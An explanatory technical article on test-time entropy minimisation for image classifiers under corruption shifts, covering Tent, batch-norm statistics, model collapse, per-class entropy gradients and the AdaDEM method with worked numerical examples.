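# Test-time entropy minimisation under distribution shift, and how selective methods handle noise from low-probability classes

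## How a classifier adapts to corrupted inputs without labels

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model on unlabelled test data while it makes predictions on them. The usual example is an image classifier that learned from clear photographs and then has to work in fog, or with a camera that adds noise. The original training data may be unavailable because of privacy or bandwidth limits, so adaptation uses only the model and the incoming images. Entropy minimisation, which *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes as the dominant choice, adjusts a small share of the model's weights to make its predictions more confident. It needs little computation and often cuts the error rate considerably, but it can also ruin the model.

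The objective may be part of the problem. Entropy sums over every class the classifier can predict, a thousand in the standard tests, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to a given image. If the terms for these unlikely classes push the weights in a direction that true labels would not, leaving them out might be better. An older method leaves out entire images whose predictions look unreliable.

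*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) distinguishes three settings. A model may go over a whole unlabelled test set several times before making predictions, adapt to each batch of images separately, or work online, processing each batch once and carrying what it has learned over to the next. Entropy minimisation usually runs online.

### Corrupted images as a test

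A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) classify these shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the relationship between input and label stays the same, as when a dog is photographed in fog. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a diagnostic model is used in a region where the disease is more common. Most research on adaptation deals with covariate shift, and much of it uses the same benchmarks.

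Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the main one, ImageNet-C, by damaging the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
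- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of each image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to 10,000 small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C applies them to a version with 100 classes.

Corruption raises the error rate of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 23.9% on clean ImageNet images to about 61%, averaged over all corruption types and severities. At the highest severity, its accuracy averages 18%, ranging from 59% under changed brightness to 2% under Gaussian noise. Some papers report results for all five severities and others only for the fifth, the highest, so their figures often can't be compared directly.

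### From logits to entropy

A classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Prediction entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

A prediction's entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. Here are two predictions by an imaginary four-class classifier, for which the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$.

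| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Truck | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: logits | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Confident: probabilities | 0.969 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.168 |
| Unsure: logits | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Unsure: probabilities | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 1.245 |

Dog contributes only 0.030 to the entropy of the confident prediction. The other 0.137, about four fifths, comes from three classes that share 3% of the probability. With more classes the imbalance grows. Take a thousand classes, give the top one a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999. The entropy is 1.02, and the 999 unlikely classes supply 0.92 of it. If the same 0.1 sat on a single rival, the entropy would be 0.33. Two predictions can therefore agree on the winner and on its probability and still differ threefold in entropy. (How hard the unlikely classes push on the weights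 is a question about the gradient, and the size of their terms does not settle it.)

### Why confidence can stand in for labels

Training with labels raises the probability of the correct class. Without labels, the nearest substitute is the class the model already ranks first, and raising its probability helps only if that class is usually correct. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) checked this on CIFAR-100-C in *Tent*, the paper that brought entropy minimisation to test time. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. Their evidence that lowering entropy also lowers loss is weaker. Both fell in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

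In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed adding the entropy of predictions on unlabelled examples to the supervised training loss, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Under the standard likelihood, unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels, so using them requires an assumption. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little. Predictions are uncertain near a decision boundary, so lowering their entropy tends to move the boundary out of dense parts of the data and into the sparse gaps between clusters. Chapelle and Zien called the same idea the cluster assumption and built several learning algorithms on it in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*.

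Grandvalet and Bengio simulated two clusters in 50 dimensions. The entropy term cut the average error of logistic regression from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known, and unlabelled examples helped most where the clusters barely overlapped. They then deliberately broke the assumption by running the true class boundary through the middle of each cluster. The entropy term did no harm, but only because cross-validation, which tunes settings on held-out labelled examples, had reduced its weight almost to zero. A model that adapts at test time has no labelled examples for this tuning, and in Tent the entropy is the whole loss.

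Entropy also doesn't depend on whether a prediction is correct. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 to 0.1 has the same entropy as one of 0.1 to 0.9. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses this symmetry to argue that very different classifiers can reach the same minimum. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify the assumption that confident predictions are usually correct as the weak point of a method that is otherwise simple and needs little compute.

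Confident images may not explain why entropy minimisation works. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports experiments that removed groups of images from the data, including one that made up 45% of the dataset and had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole dataset. The findings suggested that accuracy and entropy on individual images matter less than previously thought, and removing images by their initial entropy gave similar results. This is relevant to methods designed entirely around choosing the right images.

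### What a normalisation layer does

Tent works on a network's normalisation layers. These sit between the other layers and keep the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, on a steady scale. Each one subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learnable scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each channel (a channel holds the responses of one feature detector across the image):

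$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The scales and shifts are the affine parameters. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) describes how normalisation layers differ in which activations they use to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Batch norm uses one channel across all the images in a batch, while layer norm uses all the channels of a single image. Group norm divides the channels of a single image into groups, 32 by default, and standardises each group separately.

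Batch norm's output for an image depends on the other images in the batch, and a small batch gives poor estimates of the mean and variance. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 with batch norm and with group norm. With 32 images per processor, the error was 23.6% for batch norm and 24.1% for group norm. With two images per processor, batch norm's error rose to 34.7%, while group norm's stayed at 24.1%.

After training, a batch-norm network normally switches to fixed statistics from the training set, which makes its outputs deterministic. Under a distribution shift, these statistics don't match the new inputs, so the normalised activations no longer have the zero mean and unit variance that every later layer relies on.

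### Tent, batch by batch

Before the first batch, Tent collects the affine parameters of every normalisation layer, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. It freezes all other weights and discards the stored training statistics.

1. A batch of unlabelled images comes in. Wang and colleagues used 64 images for ImageNet and 128 for CIFAR.
2. During the forward pass, each batch-norm layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from this batch.
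3. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model gives its predictions.
4. Tent averages the entropy of those predictions over the batch.
5. One backward pass yields the gradient of the mean entropy with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the optimiser takes one step downhill.
6. The next batch comes in and meets the updated $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

The classifier makes its predictions for each batch before it updates, so each update benefits only later batches. Updates continue for as long as images arrive, and any harm they do also carries forward.

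The batch matters for the loss as well as for the statistics. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads. Wang and colleagues rely on shared parameters to prevent this, since one set of scales and shifts has to serve every image at once. Sharing also allows a wrong prediction to change. *CAMA* (2026) proves that an entropy step taken directly on an image's logits only widens the lead of its top class, so any correction has to come through the shared weights, as a side effect of sharpening the predictions as a whole.

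Wang and colleagues also tried adapting other parts of the network. Updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer could improve results at first but then made them worse.

### How much the statistics do alone

Step 2 doesn't use entropy, but it produces most of the accuracy gain. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced only the batch-norm statistics, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Statistics from about eight images, without any from training, were enough to beat the unadapted network, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32 images. All 25 standard architectures they tried improved. However, large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did not benefit, and the largest of these became slightly worse.

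Setting their result beside Tent's separates the two contributions. The figures are error rates in percent.

| Test set | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, highest severity | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 60.8 | 49.9 | 44.0 |

The unadapted ImageNet-C figure comes from Schneider and colleagues and the others from Wang and colleagues, so the last row is slightly less exact than the first two. New statistics account for nearly nine tenths of the total drop on CIFAR-10-C, about four fifths on CIFAR-100-C and about two thirds on ImageNet-C. The entropy step accounts for the remaining 3 to 6 percentage points.

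Wang and colleagues presented the 44.0% as a new record for ImageNet-C. The best specially trained network in their comparison reached 47.4%, and Tent needed no retraining. But Schneider and colleagues, working at the same time, got down to 35.5% with new statistics alone, starting from a ResNet-50 trained on heavily augmented images.

The entropy step's share is small, but it seems to have a different kind of effect from updating the normalisation statistics. Wang and colleagues compared the internal features of adapted networks on noisy CIFAR-100 images. Updating the statistics moved the features back towards those of clean images, while Tent moved them away again, closer to those of a network that had adapted using the true labels. This is the paper's best evidence that the entropy gradient can approximate a supervised one.

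Tent does not always help. It brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new test sets collected by repeating the plan used for the originals. On a hard shift from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Networks with group norm or layer norm have no stored batch statistics to replace, so step 2 does not change them. Any gain or loss from adaptation therefore comes from the entropy step, which makes these networks better suited to studying noise in the entropy loss.

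### Collapse

Collapse occurs when the adapted model gives nearly all inputs the same class. The objective does not penalise this because, as *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out, a model can bring the entropy close to zero by producing near one-hot outputs (almost all the probability on one class) for every image, whatever the images show. *CAMA* shows that once every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the mean entropy. At a mean entropy of 0.1, that average is at least 90%, and further minimisation pushes it towards one.

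In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group norm, using images with Gaussian noise. Adaptation stayed stable at severity 3, but at severity 5 the model collapsed, with its predictions drifting into a single class. Around the onset of the collapse, the gradient grew suddenly and then shrank almost to nothing. A collapsed model is unlikely to recover by itself because such a small gradient hardly changes the weights.

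### The order in which images arrive

Tent's original corruption tests used one corruption at a time, with the classes in random order. Data in deployment rarely arrives this way, so researchers have built harder test streams that better reflect it.

In a continual stream, one corruption follows another without the model being reset or given any signal that the corruption has changed. Maharana and colleagues warn that early errors can compound in this setting and that the model can forget what it learned before deployment. The usual protocol runs through all 15 corruptions, with 10,000 images per corruption for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. Some versions repeat the whole sequence ten times, while others blend each corruption gradually into the next or bring back earlier ones at irregular intervals.

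A mixed stream puts several corruptions into the same batch, so a single $\mu$ and $\sigma$ must fit all of them. In a class-ordered stream, images arrive one class after another, much as consecutive frames from a car's camera show the same few objects. This ordering adds a label shift to the covariate shift, and the batch statistics then describe the current class instead of the corruption. Batches can also be small, in the extreme case a single image.

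Niu and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on three of these streams with three networks. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent, mixed corruptions | Tent, class order | Tent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 18.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 13.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer norm | 29.9 | 16.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |

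Random guessing among a thousand classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so the batch-norm network is close to chance. Networks with group norm or layer norm do better, but still poorly. The transformer's 47.3% is an average over both successes and failures. On the class-ordered stream, its accuracy rose from 29.1% to 54.4% under defocus blur but fell from 6.7% to 1.4% under shot noise. The ranking reverses on a shuffled stream with severe Gaussian noise, where Tent works with batch norm but leaves the group-norm network worse than it was without adaptation. Bad batch statistics are therefore one cause of failure, and the entropy loss must contain another.

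### Where unreliable information enters the loss

For a batch of $B$ images and $C$ classes, Tent minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} -p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

The entropy loss sums one term for each class of each image, and noise can enter it in two ways.

If corruption has left an image unrecognisable, the whole prediction is guesswork, but that prediction's entropy still affects the updates to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ like any other. A sample filter addresses this by deciding which test samples may update the model. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* describes discarding images above a fixed entropy threshold as the standard way to stabilise adaptation, and EATA and SAR both do this.

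An image's prediction may be worth keeping even if some of its class probabilities are not. Low-probability classes are those that rank low in the prediction for one image, regardless of how rare they are in the data. For example, truck may rank last for one image and first for the next. Class truncation computes the entropy over only the $k$ most likely classes for each image.

The two remedies can treat the same image in opposite ways. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 to two similar dog breeds and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other 998 classes. The entropy is 3.16, high enough for a typical filter to discard the image, although 2.43 of it comes from those 998 classes. Truncation to the top two classes would keep the image and remove only the 2.43 contributed by the rest.

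## What the entropy gradient does to each class

Unlikely classes can contribute most of a prediction's entropy, but Tent updates the network's scales and shifts using the entropy's gradient rather than its value. This gradient is backpropagated from the logits, so an unlikely class's influence depends on how much the entropy changes when that class's logit changes slightly.

### The derivative for one class

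Raising one logit changes every probability, because softmax makes the probabilities share a fixed total:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_c} = p_j\,(\mathbb{1}[j=c] - p_c)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[j=c]$ is one when $j$ and $c$ are the same class and zero otherwise. Differentiating $H$ through each probability gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -\sum_j \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_c}(\log p_j + 1) = -p_c(\log p_c + 1) + p_c\sum_j p_j(\log p_j + 1)$$

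The last sum equals $1 - H$, so the ones cancel and leave

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = p_c\,(-\log p_c - H)$$

The quantity $-\log p_c$ measures how surprising class $c$ would be, and $H$ is the probability-weighted average surprise over all classes. The bracket compares the two. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the logits of classes that are less surprising than average, which are those with $p_c > e^{-H}$, and lowers the rest.

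Entropy minimisation lowers a class's logit when its probability is below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. This threshold is $1/C$ for a uniform prediction over $C$ classes and rises to 1 for a certain one, so a class with a probability below $1/C$ is always pushed down. The most probable class is never pushed down, because it has the smallest $-\log p$ and entropy is the probability-weighted average of $-\log p$ over all classes. Among the classes that are pushed down, the push is strongest near a probability of $e^{-H}/e$, about 37% of the threshold. Below that point, the push weakens as the probability falls.

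The derivatives of all classes sum to $H - H = 0$, so the upward and downward pushes always balance. They are all zero for a uniform prediction, because every class is exactly as surprising as the average. They are also all zero for a one-hot prediction, because the predicted class has zero surprise and the others have zero probability.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, derive the same formula and object that the gradient is dense, meaning it is nonzero for practically every class, whether or not the class is related to the model's mistake. Their own loss has zero gradient for all classes except those near the top and their closest rivals.

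### Two classes at a time

Since the probabilities add up to one, the derivative also has a pairwise form:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -\sum_{c'} p_c\,p_{c'}\log\frac{p_c}{p_{c'}}$$

*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) uses a version of this formula to study CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it against written class names. The paper examines methods that make many random crops of one image, keep the crops with the most confident predictions, and lower the entropy of their average prediction. With a single crop, the paper's formula reduces to the one above.

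Each pair of classes contributes the product $p_c\,p_{c'}$ multiplied by a log ratio. The product is close to zero unless both classes have some probability, so other pairs contribute little. The sign of the log ratio sets the direction of the contribution and depends only on which class has the higher probability. The formula does not account for whether that ranking is reliable.

A crop with a one-hot prediction contributes nothing to the update, because the entropy gradient is zero when one class has all the probability. Selecting the most confident crops therefore keeps those that contribute least. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies, Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that selecting crops raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03 points. These crop-selection methods discard their updates after each image,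 so the result doesn't carry over to Tent, where small updates accumulate over thousands of images.

### A prediction over five classes

The prediction (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of about 1.238, which puts the dividing line at 0.290. The last row of the table shows the probabilities after a descent step of size one directly on the logits.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
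|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Surprise, $-\log p_c$ | 0.693 | 1.204 | 2.303 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| Derivative of $H$ | −0.272 | −0.010 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Probability after the step | 0.575 | 0.266 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The runner-up's probability, 0.30, is just above the threshold, so its logit rises slightly. Only three classes' logits fall, and those classes together hold just 20% of the probability. Class 3's logit falls the most because its probability is close to 0.107, where the downward push is strongest in this example.

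A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability. The runner-up's probability drops from 0.30 to 0.27 even though its logit rises, because the leader's logit rises much more. This is consistent with a lemma in *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2023) that lowering the entropy raises the probability of the top class and lowers the combined probability of all the others. If the runner-up is the correct class, the step makes the prediction worse, whereas a step with true labels would have raised the runner-up's probability and lowered the leader's.

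### A thousand classes

ImageNet has far more unlikely classes than this. Suppose one class has a probability of 0.6 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.4 evenly, so each has a probability of about 0.0004. The entropy is 3.436 and the dividing line is 0.032. The top class has a derivative of −1.755, and each unlikely class has a derivative of about 0.0018, roughly a thousandth as large in magnitude. The 999 small derivatives add up to 1.755, equal in magnitude to the top class's derivative.

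Whether the unlikely classes matter seems to depend on how one adds them up.

| Measure | Top class | Other 999 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| Euclidean length | 1.755 | 0.056 |
| Share of squared length | 99.9% | 0.1% |

By the sum of absolute values, the unlikely classes make up half the gradient. The Euclidean norm squares each component before adding, and squaring makes a thousand tiny numbers almost disappear. Deleting all 999 components would turn the gradient by less than two degrees. (Leaving the classes out of the entropy is a different operation, because $H$ appears in the top class's derivative too.)

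The unlikely classes also affect the size of the top class's derivative. If the remaining 0.4 moves from many unlikely classes to a single rival, the derivative shrinks from −1.755 to −0.097, although the top class's probability is still 0.6. The pairwise form explains the difference. The products of the probabilities add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both cases, but the log ratio is 0.41 against the single rival and 7.31 against a class with a probability of 0.0004. So an image whose probability is split between two dog breeds hardly changes the weights, while one with the same top probability and the rest spread thinly over all the other classes pushes 18 times as hard.

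### Back through the classifier's weights

Tent doesn't adjust logits directly. The last layer computes each logit from the image's features $h$, a list of numbers that all classes share, using a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$:

$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial h} = \sum_c \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c}\,w_c$$

The gradient with respect to the features is therefore a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. In the thousand-class example, descent moves the features along $1.755\,(w_1 - \bar w)$, towards the top class's weight vector $w_1$ and away from $\bar w$, the average weight vector of the 999 unlikely classes.

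The two ways of adding up the derivatives correspond to two arrangements of these vectors, if all have the same length. The combined push of the 999 vectors would be 1.755 times the length of one vector if they all pointed the same way, but only 0.056 times that length if they were at right angles to one another. The pushes could also cancel almost completely if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. A real classifier probably lies somewhere in between, since similar classes tend to have similar weight vectors, so neither norm alone measures the influence of unlikely classes.

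*STAG* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss to an existing adaptation method. Before adaptation, it feeds each class's weight vector into the classifier as if it were an image's features and computes a reference direction from the entropy gradient. During adaptation, the added loss aligns the gradient for the predicted class with that class's reference. The reference can mix the weight vectors of all classes, as the full gradient does, or use only the class's own.

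On a vision transformer facing severe Gaussian noise, Tent alone reached 42.2% accuracy. Adding references built from all classes raised this to 49.2%, and own-class references raised it to 52.1%. Own-class references also did better with the sample-filtering methods EATA, SAR and DeYO. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from the other classes. However, the advantage depended on using only the top-ranked class for each image. With soft labels, which spread the weight over several classes, the all-class references did better with three of the four methods, though with Tent they lowered accuracy to 29.8%. The test concerns an added loss, so it is only indirect evidence about the entropy's own gradient.

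The chain rule carries the gradient from the features back to the scales and shifts. Sukumar and Thayasiyam note that the logit gradient is a factor in the update whichever weights a method adapts, so an image with a zero logit gradient contributes nothing. But the logits may not move in the direction their derivatives predict, because all classes depend on the same weights. In the CLIP methods they studied, a given class's logit moved in the expected direction only 61.5% of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from the optimiser, Adam, whose first step keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. Those methods restart Adam for every image and Tent does not, so its figure may differ.

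### Splitting the entropy into a reward and a penalty

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, take the gradient apart in another way. Since $\log p_c$ equals $z_c$ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, the entropy is the sum of two terms:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c z_c + \log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Minimising the first term rewards likely classes by raising their logits. Minimising the second, the log-sum-exp, lowers every logit by an amount equal to the class's probability, which makes it a penalty on confident classes. The reward for class $c$ is

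$$r_c = p_c\Big(z_c - \sum_j p_j z_j + 1\Big)$$

and subtracting the penalty $p_c$ gives back the descent direction of the full entropy. Here is the split for the five-class example, with positive numbers for a logit that goes up.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.772 | 0.310 | −0.006 | −0.038 | −0.038 |
| Penalty | −0.500 | −0.300 | −0.100 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
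| Total | 0.272 | 0.010 | −0.106 | −0.088 | −0.088 |

The reward strongly raises the two likely classes and has little effect on the others. The penalty cancels most of the gain for the most likely class and nearly all of it for the second. It also accounts for about 70% of the downward push on the three unlikely classes.

Dropping the penalty would let the likely classes keep their full reward, but nothing would then stop the model from lowering the first term without limit by raising all its logits equally, which changes no prediction.

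### Confident images and easy classes

Ma and colleagues identify two faults in the combined formula. In the first, which they call reward collapse, the reward and the penalty cancel as a prediction approaches certainty, so the most confident images contribute almost nothing. The table shows the size of the gradient for the top class when a thousand-class model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

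| Probability of the top class | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on its logit | 0.424 | 1.272 | 1.755 | 0.819 | 0.114 | 0.014 |

An image predicted with probability 0.6 has about 15 times the influence of one predicted with probability 0.99, because the softmax output hardly changes with the logits when a prediction is nearly certain. However, Lin and colleagues show that with two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the predicted probability $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows in size without limit as $p$ approaches one.

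Ma and colleagues consider it a fault that the gradient vanishes for confident predictions, because these are more reliable. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since training with labels also gives a vanishing gradient once the model is certain of the correct class, and it works well. At test time, however, the less certain images dominate the update and have no labels to correct them.

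The second fault is easy-class bias. Entropy minimisation pushes up the score of each image's top class, and all images share the same scales and shifts, so a class that often comes first gains an advantage on other images too. Ma and colleagues adapted a vision transformer with the ordinary entropy loss on images with Gaussian noise, using equal numbers from each class. The model's predictions still became heavily concentrated on some classes, which in the extreme is called collapse.

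### AdaDEM

Ma and colleagues' first remedy adds two settings to the loss. A temperature $\tau$ softens the probabilities in the reward term, so that images the model classifies confidently keep more of their reward, and a weight $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens the penalty. They searched for the best values using the labels of about 20% of the test images. A deployed model has no such labels, so the tuned version, DEM\*, is a reference point for what the entropy loss could achieve.

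AdaDEM (adaptive decoupled entropy minimisation) needs neither labels nor tuning of the two settings. For an image whose top class is $k$, its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_c (p_c - \bar p_{k,c})\,z_c, \qquad \delta = \sum_c |r_c|$$

The optimiser treats $\delta$ and $\bar p_k$ as constants, so a descent step pushes the logit of class $c$ by $(r_c - \bar p_{k,c})/\delta$.

Dividing by $\delta$ reduces the influence of images with uncertain predictions. $\delta$ is close to 1 for a nearly certain prediction and 3.7 for the thousand-class example with a top probability of 0.6. Used alone, the division would reduce that example's influence from 15 times that of an image at 0.99 to 5 times. It can't remove reward collapse, because the reward and the penalty still cancel when the prediction is certain.

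AdaDEM's other change addresses that by replacing the penalty $p_c$ with $\bar p_{k,c}$, a running average of past predictions for images whose top class was $k$. The average starts out uniform, and each batch that contains such images contributes a tenth of the new average. Suppose the model is almost certain that an image shows a truck. The reward and the ordinary penalty would both be close to 1 and cancel. But if the model has hardly ever predicted truck before, the average is near 1/1000, which leaves an upward push of almost 1. After ten batches of near-certain truck predictions, the average is about 0.65 and the push has dropped to 0.35. Classes that the model predicts often and confidently thus lose most of their push, while rarely predicted ones keep theirs. A confident mistake also gets a strong push if the model rarely predicts that class.

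AdaDEM keeps every image and leaves all classes in the sum, including unlikely ones. It changes how much each image counts and how strongly the loss suppresses familiar classes.

### What the changes achieve

Ma and colleagues tested the versions on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They reset the model before each of the 15 corruptions in the single-corruption streams, but never in the continual stream. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three random image orders.

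| Loss | ResNet-50, single | ResNet-50, continual | ViT-B/16, single | ViT-B/16, continual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.5 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Tent (full entropy) | 40.0 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| Reward term only | 41.7 | 36.1 | 48.6 | 63.0 |
| DEM\*, tuned with labels | 41.8 | 39.0 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| AdaDEM, division by δ only | 43.7 | 37.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 |
| AdaDEM, running average only | 44.4 | 37.5 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
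| AdaDEM | 44.8 | 37.7 | 61.5 | 63.2 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The 31.5% for ResNet-50 is well above the 18% for a network that keeps its batch-norm statistics from training. It is close to the 32.2% that Lin and colleagues measured after replacing only those statistics, so this baseline probably includes that replacement.

Removing the penalty improves results in three of the four columns but lowers the transformer's score on single corruptions by 4.5 points, so the penalty is sometimes useful. Replacing it with the running average improves all four. On its own, this replacement does at least as well as the division by δ in every column, which suggests that limiting the influence of familiar classes matters more than rebalancing images the model is sure and unsure about. AdaDEM beats the label-tuned version on single corruptions but falls slightly short of it on the continual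 stream. On that stream, Tent makes ResNet-50 slightly worse than no adaptation, while AdaDEM improves it by about 6 points.

Part of AdaDEM's advantage over Tent may come from better-sized steps, and some of Tent's losses come from the optimiser and its settings. Ma and colleagues found that AdaDEM works over a tenfold wider range of learning rates. The Tent results in the table use plain gradient descent. On the transformer's continual stream, Tent's accuracy was 58.6% with plain gradient descent and 48.5% with Adam, while AdaDEM reached 64.4%.

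AdaDEM also improves some methods that already filter samples. On the transformer's single-corruption streams, it raised EATA from 62.2% to 65.3% and SAR from 54.2% to 65.7%, but left DeYO unchanged at 62.6%.

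## When the push on unlikely classes is noise

In *Attention Bootstrapping for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that unlikely classes cause some of the trouble with entropy minimisation, because under a distribution shift a model's predictions for these classes become less reliable and their gradients become noisy. Their method, principal entropy minimisation, leaves these classes out of the entropy sum. Most other researchers look for the noise in whole samples. In their 2026 survey, for example, Niu and colleagues treat gradient reliability as a matter of selecting and reweighting samples.

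If noise means any difference from the gradient that true labels would give, the claim is easy to check by hand, one class at a time.

### The gradient that labels would give

Training with labels minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$$

A descent step raises the true class's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability.

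For a wrong class whose probability is below the threshold $e^{-H}$, the labelled derivative is $p_c$ and the entropy derivative is $p_c(-\log p_c - H)$. Both are positive, so both push the class down, and the entropy derivative is wrong only in size, by a factor of $-\log p_c - H$.

In the thousand-class example with a top probability of 0.6, this factor is 4.39 for every unlikely class. If the top class is correct, its upward push is also 4.39 times what labels would give, so the entropy gradient and the label gradient point in exactly the same direction and the 999 unlikely classes add no directional error.

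An uneven tail does add some noise, because the factor grows as a class's probability falls. In the five-class example, the factor is 1.06 for class 3 and 1.76 for classes 4 and 5, so entropy minimisation pushes too hard on the least likely classes relative to the others.

If the true class is itself unlikely, entropy minimisation pushes it in the wrong direction, down, whereas training with labels would push it up strongly. The table compares the entropy gradient for the prediction (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) with the labelled gradient for different true classes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

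| Gradient | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Cosine with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.272 | −0.010 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.088 | |
| Labels, class 1 true | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Labels, class 2 true | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| Labels, class 3 true | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.66 |
| Labels, class 4 true | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0.05 | −0.58 |

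The cosine's numerator multiplies the two gradients class by class and sums the products, so we can see how much each class contributes to the disagreement. When class 2 is the true class, the three unlikely classes contribute +0.019, which favours agreement, while class 1 contributes −0.136. When class 4 is the true class, it contributes −0.084, and class 1 again contributes −0.136. So even when the true class is ranked low, the larger part of the disagreement comes from raising class 1, the incorrect top prediction.

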